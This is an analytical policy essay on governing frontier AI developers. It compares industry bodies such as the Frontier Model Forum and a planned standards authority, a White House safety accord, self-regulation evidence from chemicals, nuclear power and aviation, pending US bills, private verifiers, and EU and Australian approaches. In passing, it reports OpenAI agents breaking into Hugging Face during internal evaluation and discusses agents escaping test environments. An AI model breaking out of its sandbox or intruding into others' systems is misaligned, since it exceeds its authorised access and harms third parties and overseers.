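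This spending supports the case for letting several groups speak for developers. If one association had held the exclusive right to speak for frontier developers in 2026, it would have had to leave out either Anthropic's or Meta's view on how much regulation the country needed. Members probably stay in the Forum partly because they argue about legislation elsewhere.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

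The Forum shares information and publishes advice, but it does not certify anyone. After Hassabis proposed his standards body in July, the White House considered a public-private regulator that could have done so, and officials drafted an executive order, but the draft stalled. 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, attributes the delay to public opposition from Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both of whom had questioned new regulation of AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says that the draft failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both explanations could be true, because Huang had become an informal adviser to Trump, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026).

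The White House then reportedly told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Congress was making little progress ahead of the November midterm elections. The three companies had wanted a body under federal oversight but went ahead without it. They plan to create the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modelled on FINRA.

李 lists four planned tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. It would specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises, many of which are too general to check. It would also accredit independent auditors, because at present developers can hire almost anyone to do an audit.

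The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already runs some tests, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up with new models. The group had not settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. SAFA follows the general design of FINRA, which can punish companies, but no one had yet set out what SAFA could do to a company that failed to meet its standards.

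Reports differ on how far the plan has advanced. ETV Bharat reported in September that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI policy adviser to Trump, about running SAFA, and had also contacted Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. According to 李, the group had not formally approached some of the people on its list, which included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The companies have said less. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body, and three days earlier Hassabis had referred to "our proposal". The Information gave the end of the year or early 2027 as the target for opening, and by early December 2026 none of the three companies appeared to have announced that SAFA had opened. A regulator should treat SAFA as a proposal until it has a charter, a budget and staff.

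Voluntary bodies allow a few willing companies to start work without persuading the rest. SAFA's founders, for example, did not need Meta's consent. But the founders also write the standards before anyone else joins, and SAFA would initially leave out Meta and many developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to public worry.

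### The accord of September 2026

A few days after the SAFA plan became public, Trump brought technology executives to the White House. Six of them signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, subtitled Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended but did not sign.

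The text runs to one page and commits each company to four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats, and it ensures that models do not break into technical systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and gets problems fixed.
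3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

Banks use a similar arrangement, in which the people who take risks, the people who check them and the auditors report by separate routes. It can work well because a safety engineer overruled by a product manager can still report the problem by another route. But the accord has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Each company could choose an auditor that defines a serious problem differently, and nobody could compare the results. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards. SAFA's planned accreditation of auditors would fill part of this gap if the other signatories accepted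 it.

The accord carries no penalties either. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism and described the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump opposed. The phrase "morally binding" came from Trump, who told reporters that the companies would "be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. The accord's text leaves open the possibility that Congress or regulators will later turn the commitments into law.

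On 3 December officials met the six companies and set dates. CNA reported that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each would also "aim to" have its board committee meet by then. (The White House listed SpaceX, which had bought xAI, in place of xAI.) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported the same commitments three days later. If the companies meet these dates, they will have gone from a one-page statement to outside auditors in about three months, and few legislatures could move that fast.

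The list of signatories is the best recent evidence for the voluntary approach. Huang and Zuckerberg had opposed a public-private regulator, but both could sign the accord because each company kept control of its own safety programme. xAI and Nvidia, which were outside the Forum, also signed, though Forum members Microsoft and Amazon did not. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start". A compulsory scheme would have covered all eight companies in principle, but the White House had just failed to create one.

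At an AI safety event two weeks before the signing, Senator Bernie Sanders asked for binding international rules instead of voluntary standards. Bill Gates also said that month that self-regulation was not enough for AI. They object that a company will keep a voluntary promise only until it becomes expensive. Other industries provide evidence on that claim.

### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

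In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Public trust in the chemical industry fell, and companies that had never had a serious accident suffered along with Union Carbide. Canadian producers responded with a programme called Responsible Care. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988 and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as plant safety, pollution and transport, and they assessed their own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it did not do so in the programme's first decade.

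Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that factories reported to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would normally release. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than companies outside the programme, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

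King and Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme and concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions. Members benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not they spend money on cleaner equipment, so some companies join only for the reputation. A voluntary AI body could have the same problem. A developer that had skimped on testing would have a strong reason to join, and might gain more from membership than a careful competitor would.

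Members differed from non-members before the programme began, so comparisons between them are uncertain. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and still found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. But in a companion paper, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by about three a year for every hundred plants, or 69 per cent.

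One likely reason for the difference is who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own plant, kills its workers and alarms customers across the industry, while routine emissions mostly harm people who live nearby. If that is right, a voluntary AI association should do fairly well at preventing failures that embarrass its members, such as agents breaking into other companies' computers. It should do worse where the harm spreads widely or comes to light years later, and a regulator would have to set the rules there. The chemical industry's association eventually stopped relying on members' own assessments and required certification by outside auditors, which the AI accord has included from the beginning.

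### When self-regulation is more than symbolic

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel asked when companies keep promises to police themselves. Their study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), covered American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency had a policy of reducing penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Short and Toffel treated participation in that kind of self-policing as a public commitment, then checked whether compliance improved afterwards.

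Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments when inspectors often visited both them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments.

The public backstop that worked best was a regulator who routinely inspected everyone, and the one that worked worst was a regulator who demanded promises under threat. The result about threats is surprising at first, because a backstop is itself a kind of threat. Short and Toffel attribute it to companies' motives. A company that volunteers freely may come to see compliance as its own responsibility, while one that volunteers under threat of a penalty tends to do what will make the penalty go away. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could add to ordinary enforcement but could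 not replace it.

The AI accord has little of this support. No federal inspector regularly visits the six companies to check whether their controls work. CAISI tests some models, but with the companies' agreement. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. That gives officials some information, though much of it comes from the companies. The finding about poor compliers also weakens the hope that a voluntary association will reform the least careful developer, since that developer is the least likely to do what it has promised.

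These factories dealt with familiar pollutants under a decades-old law. Frontier developers face new risks and only a few, untested laws, so the size of the effects may be different. The direction is probably the same, because companies behave better when someone is likely to check.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Supporters of self-regulation usually cite the American nuclear industry, which is their best example. The utilities that set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after Three Mile Island understood that another accident at any plant could close all of them. Joseph Rees's study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger and draws on interviews and documents rather than a statistical comparison.

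INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other utilities, to spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch operators at work, interview managers and write a confidential report. INPO then grades the plant. Rees describes how INPO shared the grades with all the utilities' chief executives at their annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew it was badly run. The industry's mutual insurer also used the grades to help set premiums and would not insure a utility outside INPO.

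Plants became much more reliable. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tightened its rules and inspections over the same period. Every nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with.

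Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania comes closest to showing what INPO could do alone. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had not fixed the problems. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the reactors to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company's leadership a scathing assessment, with the rest of the industry's support, and the top executives soon left. Peer pressure helped to force out the management, but only after the regulator had closed the plant. Rees reports that people in the industry saw the NRC as a "gorilla in the closet", which INPO could point to when a utility would not listen.

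INPO's visitors and the NRC's inspectors both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers there discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Membership in the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is legally voluntary, but a utility that left would lose its insurance and attract the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's attention. So INPO succeeded without giving its members the freedom to leave that makes voluntary associations attractive to companies. The utilities were also easier to organize than AI developers are. In the 1980s most had regional monopolies, so they could share embarrassing information without losing customers to one another, and they could often pass the cost of improvements on to customers. OpenAI and Google compete for the same customers and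 engineers, and each would like to know what the other's next model can do.

AI developers share the danger that *Hostages of Each Other* describes among nuclear plant operators, that one company's trouble can spread to the others. The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 soon led to pressure on OpenAI. The episode also showed that the federal government already has something like the NRC's power to shut a plant. But it lacks the equivalent of the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at each plant every day and can tell the regulator whether a shutdown is justified. An AI association that used the threat of government action to keep its members in line would be relying on officials who can stop a model but often cannot tell, without the developer's help, whether they need to.

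## The case for dealing with each developer directly

The third position starts from the premise that officials who cannot judge a model without its developer's help could hire people who can. The regulator would deal with each developer directly, not through an industry body. It would write the rules, collect reports from each of them, and either test the models itself or license outsiders to test them. Companies could still form associations and lobby through them, but an association would have no better right to be heard than a university or a consumer group.

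Many people support this position because they distrust self-regulation. In a September 2026 letter, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen urged the Senate to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation signed and published the letter (ARI, 2026). Two months later, Representative Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" when she presented the outline of a bill (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). That is an overstatement, since American stockbrokers do much of their own policing through FINRA. A better argument is that frontier AI does not have the problem that made an intermediary useful for brokers.

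### A handful of companies

FINRA covers thousands of firms, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier AI developers at roughly five. The paper suggests that with so few, the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new set of private assessors could.

Lawmakers have made a similar distinction. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for "very large" developers, defined as those that have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Only a few companies could meet both conditions.

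A regulator with five companies to watch can give each one its own team. The Federal Reserve already works this way with the eight largest and most complex American banks, which it supervises through a separate programme even though they also belong to several trade associations. A regulator also learns more by asking each company the same question than by receiving a joint answer. Suppose it asks how long each company takes to notice that an agent has escaped its test environment, and four say hours while the fifth says weeks. The regulator then knows where to send its inspectors, whereas an industry body might have reported only that detection times vary.

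Because there are only a few frontier developers, a regulator can easily talk to each one, but their small number does much less to help it understand their models. An agency needs nearly the same expertise to judge one frontier model as to judge five, and governments have little of it. Under several American proposals, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, would run or supervise the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a requirement to pass tests before release would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up.

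Governments can hire such people if they decide to. Britain started what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023 with £100 million and recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has no legal power over developers, but it tests their models by agreement. At the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates for a good AI engineer, an agency with 200 of them would spend $200 million a year on them. Five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top class would together spend more than $16 billion a year on AI, so a levy of a little over one per cent of that spending would pay for the agency. Persuading Congress to allow the levy and the salaries would be harder. In the July text, the registration fee would cover only the cost of running the register.

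### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei has argued for a public agency more fully than any other head of a laboratory. In 2025 and early 2026, his company, Anthropic, supported state laws that made developers publish their safety procedures and report incidents. He thought nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had arrived, citing the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws.

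Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the whole fleet if a fault appears later. He would require testing for every AI model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. He would confine that power to the four risks and add safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents promptly.

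Aviation is a model for dealing with companies directly, but it also shows the risks. The FAA has long lacked the staff to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing employees did so for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the aircraft's flight-control software and that the FAA's oversight had been badly inadequate. No trade association stood between Boeing and the FAA. A regulator that deals directly with one very large company can come to depend on it, and may be captured even without an intermediary.

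David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, objected that the proposed agency would cause delays. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compared it to the state offices that issue driving licences, which Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraint. Whether a queue forms depends on what the agency has to approve. If every new version of every model needs its own permit, Sacks is probably right unless the agency is very well staffed. If the agency inspects a company's safety practices and tests models only after large jumps in capability, the wait could be short.

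By October Anthropic was offering lawmakers something narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, citing Politico, describes a draft under which the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other part of the government could suspend a model's development or use. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the company's June proposals. But an agency that must persuade a judge that disaster is imminent has much less power than one that withholds a certificate until a manufacturer proves its product safe. The draft also shows how direct dealing can benefit a company, because Anthropic took its preferred wording to Congress without reconciling it with Meta's.

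### Three bills in Congress

Three bills before Congress in late 2026 would write direct dealing with developers into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) point out in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ on who would do the testing and how easily officials could stop a release.

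| Bill | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Uses independent verification organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan, originally with Obernolte) | Private verifiers, who assess the largest developers | The commerce secretary, in the face of an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verifiers | The government, which must approve each model before release | Yes |
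| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | No |

The FRONTIER Act deals more with companies than with individual models. At least every six months, a private verifier would assess a very large developer's safety framework, its management and how it handles the risks it finds, including those from models it uses only internally. The verifier would send its report to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not tone it down first. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test so loose that two competent verifiers could easily disagree about how much medical progress would justify a small chance of a deadly pathogen.

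Under that bill, the commerce secretary could issue an emergency order only against an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to federal court. Each violation could cost up to $10 million a day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

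Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In October, he had argued that companies under competitive pressure would struggle to keep voluntary promises, as MeriTalk reported in *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His bill would require a licence for each release, so Sacks's worry about queues applies to it more than to the others.

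The SAFE AI Act is the only proposal that relies on the government's own testers, who would examine models before a company deployed them publicly or internally. Testing before internal deployment matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in an internal evaluation, so a power to block public release would have come too late. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. If the law set the pace, developers would not need the antitrust waiver that Amodei asked for, because they would not have to make agreements with competitors.

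Evaluators who spend years in one company's offices may start to see problems as its engineers do, which is partly why US bank regulators rotate their examiners. Delay is a bigger weakness. Hashim and colleagues note that the secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the bill's other provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the bills is close to becoming law. Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trahan revised hers in November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*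 (2026).

Trade associations could still take part. The July FRONTIER text would require the regulator to follow the ordinary federal procedure for writing rules, which means publishing a draft and inviting comments from anyone. The Computer & Communications Industry Association and Public Citizen could both file objections, which would go on the public record.

### Private verifiers and regulatory markets

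An independent verification organisation is an intermediary that carries information from a company to a regulator, but unlike an industry body, it has no members and bargains for nobody. To get a licence under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its sources of funding and submit a plan of its methods. The planned SAFA could hardly pass the independence test. The government would have to revoke a licence if the holder lost its independence or let its methods go out of date. It would also have to do so if a model the holder had verified proved inadequately safe, unless the holder had reported the flaw, recommended an adequate fix and been ignored.

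Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, set out the idea behind these licences in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), before the bills were written. In their proposal, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and requires companies to buy oversight from private regulators that it has licensed. The private regulators compete for customers by finding better or cheaper ways to reach the outcome, and the government checks their results and withdraws licences from those that fail. Officials would need to know whether the private regulators' clients were safe, but they would no longer need to know the best way to test a model for deception.

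Amodei would accept either this arrangement or a government tester. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues for a market, saying that no legislature can write rules that keep up with the technology. That is a serious point, although Fathom has promoted the market model for years, so its support is unsurprising.

Checking results is difficult when the result that matters is a rare disaster. Suppose a strict verifier's only client has a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a lax verifier's only client has a 2 per cent chance. After five years, the strict verifier has about a 97.5 per cent chance of a clean record, and the lax one about 90 per cent. The government could not tell them apart by their records, though one client is four times as dangerous as the other. It would have to examine their methods, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to replace.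 Near misses would help if companies reported them honestly.

Competition may also reward lenient verifiers, because a developer that chooses its own has reason to choose an easy one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade the mortgage securities they created, and could go to another agency if they disliked the grade. Many of the top-rated securities later collapsed.

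The best evidence on how to get auditors to report accurately comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran there. Under the existing system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some randomly chosen factories, the researchers assigned the auditor at random, paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool and had others re-check a sample of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then cut their pollution.

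American proposals give the company more say in choosing its verifier. Under the FRONTIER Act, each very large developer would hire its own. Anthropic's draft would let laboratories pay evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, but an evaluator could still want to please the laboratory to win next year's contract. With about five customers, four competing verifiers would average little more than one client each, and losing that client could put a firm out of business. The small number of developers makes direct government testing practical, but it also makes a competitive market for verifiers fragile. If a government wants private verifiers, it would do better to assign them and pay them from a common levy.

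### Direct dealing in the summer of 2026

The United States already deals with developers one at a time, mostly without a statute. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary vetting scheme for advanced models, according to Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*. Obernolte and Trahan explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that developers could submit a model for a 30-day review.

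Ten days later the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five senators set out the sequence in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The order of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, but the company could not check its users' nationality. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation, it lifted the controls. Also on 26 June, OpenAI restricted public access to its new GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration, but without a comparable public order.

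Outsiders could not tell why officials issued a legal order to one company and talked with the other. The models may have posed different risks, or the difference may have come from the companies' relations with the White House, since the administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. Deciding case by case creates that suspicion even when officials act fairly.

The senators asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards, from a capability too dangerous to release, what law allowed officials to press developers informally for changes, and how a company could contest a decision. They did not object to intervention itself. House members from both parties had already asked the Commerce Department what evidence it had required before acting against Anthropic, according to Rep. Liccardo's office. The senators warned that customers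 who could not predict such orders would turn to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order, though the timing does not prove that the order caused the rise. The warning still bears on Sacks's argument, because a developer can plan around a known queue more easily than around an overnight shutdown.

An industry body would have had one clear advantage that June, because it could have demanded published criteria on behalf of all developers. A single company has good reason not to complain in public when officials can switch off its products. A voluntary association could demand published criteria as well as a recognised one could, but neither would guarantee openness, because either could also make private deals.

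Published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal would do more. The FRONTIER Act would send every emergency order to Congress and make the bill's procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still give another ground, such as national security, which they cited in June.

The White House used the same company-by-company method to follow up on the Joint Commitment. Hashim and colleagues reported that its SI Force set a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors. This amounts to a regulatory market without the licences, since no official decides which auditors are qualified or removes those who are too lenient.

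The arrangement is quick, whereas the July FRONTIER text would give the regulator 180 days to write its licensing rules, and developers up to a year after the first licence to retain a verifier. The risk is that the auditors of December 2026 will already have contracts and friends at the companies when any later licensing scheme begins, and the regulator will simply approve them.

### Europe's code and Australia's plan

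The European Union also deals with companies one at a time, but under a statute. Its AI Act places duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, and further duties on providers of models that could cause large-scale harm. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet these duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with comments from more than 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and copyright holders.

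Companies sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI individually. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign must still show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to three per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So no developer could veto the code by staying out, and the European Commission learned which companies objected to which parts. A single representative would have had to accept or reject the copyright chapter for everyone.

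The approach has drawbacks. Campaign groups complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, which is a milder form of private bargaining. The Commission must also decide whether the measures Meta and xAI use in place of the code are as good as those in it. If the Commission is lenient, the companies that signed the code will regret doing so.

Australia's planned frontier regulator would have few companies to deal with, but the leading ones have their headquarters and most of their engineers abroad. Australia is also a small market, so a developer could withhold a model there at little cost. A power to block releases would therefore give the regulator less leverage than the same power would in Washington.

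Australia's eSafety Commissioner has already dealt directly with foreign companies, and can order a single platform to explain how it handles harmful material. In 2023 she fined X A$610,500 for failing to properly answer questions about child abuse material. X challenged the order in court and lost the following year. Direct questioning can therefore work for a small country, though slowly when a company resists. The same law leaves some codes to industry associations, so Australian officials have used both methods side by side.

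An Australian regulator of frontier AI could not match CAISI or Britain's institute in testing models, and would gain little by trying. It could instead ask developers for the results they had already given those bodies, and reserve its own engineers for questions no foreign agency will investigate, such as whether an escaped agent has reached an Australian hospital or power network.

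## Whom a single body would represent

A regulator would save a lot of work if one organisation could tell it what frontier developers think and settle matters on their behalf. That organisation would need to include every developer the law binds, report accurately what they think and where they disagree, and ensure that they do what it agrees to.

A body can have one of these without the others. A club of the three most cautious laboratories could describe its members' views accurately and still leave out the company that worries the regulator most. A compulsory chamber would include everyone, but might water down its statements until they matched nobody's opinion. A trade association usually can't make promises on its members' behalf, because they have never given it that power. Developers have so far kept it. Individual companies signed the White House accord, the Paris call and the EU's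 code of practice, and the deadlines that CNA reported in December apply to each company separately.

### What the developers disagree about

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei asked the industry to improve its models more slowly. According to Fladgate, his plan called for outside evaluators with permanent access to each laboratory, common safety standards among laboratories, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis backed him in public, but Mark Zuckerberg told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported that he had already argued on X that Meta held back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety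 without asking anyone else to wait.

The developers disagree less than it first appears. In the same post, Zuckerberg called hiring independent evaluators "industry best practice" and asked for more of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Amodei wants outside evaluators too, and Altman has said that OpenAI would take a similar approach. That September, a good representative could have told ministers that the leading American developers agreed on outside evaluation but disagreed on coordination. But a body that has to produce one position will be tempted to report the agreement and leave out the disagreement, which officials drafting a law on the pace of development most need to know about.

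Developers also disagree about who should have power over a dangerous model. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block it, Hassabis wants a standards body that tests it, and Altman wants an international forum that certifies its developer. Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models that are already on sale.

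The third dispute is about open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. In July 2026 the White House was considering restrictions, partly because of Chinese open models. Jensen Huang of Nvidia organised a letter opposing the restrictions, and Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) listed Meta and Microsoft among the signatories. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* reported that 25 firms had signed and that they argued open models cost less to build on and keep a few companies from controlling prices and access. Google and OpenAI signed a few days later. Anthropic did not, and EMARKETER's *Tech alliance over open-source models could lower costs and reduce vendor lock-in* described it as the only major American laboratory that offers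 no open models.

Commercial interest and sincere opinion are hard to separate here. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells chips to people who want to run open ones. A regulator can allow for these interests if it hears from both companies, but not if it hears only a compromise between them.

| | Coordinated slowdown | Who should judge dangerous models | July letter on open models | Paris call |
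|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Proposed it | A federal agency | Did not sign | Signed |
| OpenAI | Supported it | An international forum led by the US | Signed | Signed |
| Google | Supported by Hassabis | A standards body | Signed | Did not sign |
| Meta | Opposed it | Each company, with outside evaluators | Signed | Did not sign |

No two of these companies agree on all four matters. Anthropic and OpenAI agree on the slowdown but disagree on open models, where OpenAI sides with Meta. Because the alliances change with the issue, a government could not solve the problem by recognising two bodies, as any fixed grouping will misrepresent at least one company's position on some issue.

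Positions can also change within weeks. TechCentral recalled that Musk responded to the idea of an AI regulator in June by joking about its name, a month before he praised Hassabis's framework. Zuckerberg signed the White House accord two weeks after rejecting industry-wide coordination, so an official relying on a mid-September summary would probably not have expected his signature.

### Who would be left out

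The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is the closest candidate, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want it to set standards, not lobby. It would at first leave out Meta and many developers of open models but, according to 李, could apply its standards to them later if their models become capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide this. The group had not decided who could join, so Meta might have to meet standards that three competitors wrote without it. Some people in the industry feared that developers of open models would struggle to take part in writing the standards.

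The Frontier Model Forum has been open to applicants for longer, and xAI was still outside it in July 2026. TechCentral called xAI the only major laboratory in that position, which is true only if one excludes Mistral, Cohere and the Chinese developers. The Forum's conditions help explain who is missing. According to its membership page, a company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. A developer that thinks people exaggerate the dangers can't honestly meet the first condition. A government that recognised the Forum as the industry's voice would therefore exclude that side of the argument from the start.

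A capability test would exclude fewer companies. The Forum's mission statement defines a frontier model, for membership purposes, as one that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A model a few months behind the leaders could well pass that test, so DeepSeek and Zhipu, which TechCentral described as closing in on frontier capabilities, might qualify on ability.

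Chinese companies would be unlikely to join an American body, or to be welcome in one. Members of the Forum tell one another about weaknesses in their models, and American companies would probably not tell Chinese competitors. A Chinese company would be just as wary of handing an unreleased model to testers who answer to the US government. If Hassabis's test became a condition of sale in the United States, Chinese companies might accept it to reach American customers, and would then be subject to a body that did not represent them.

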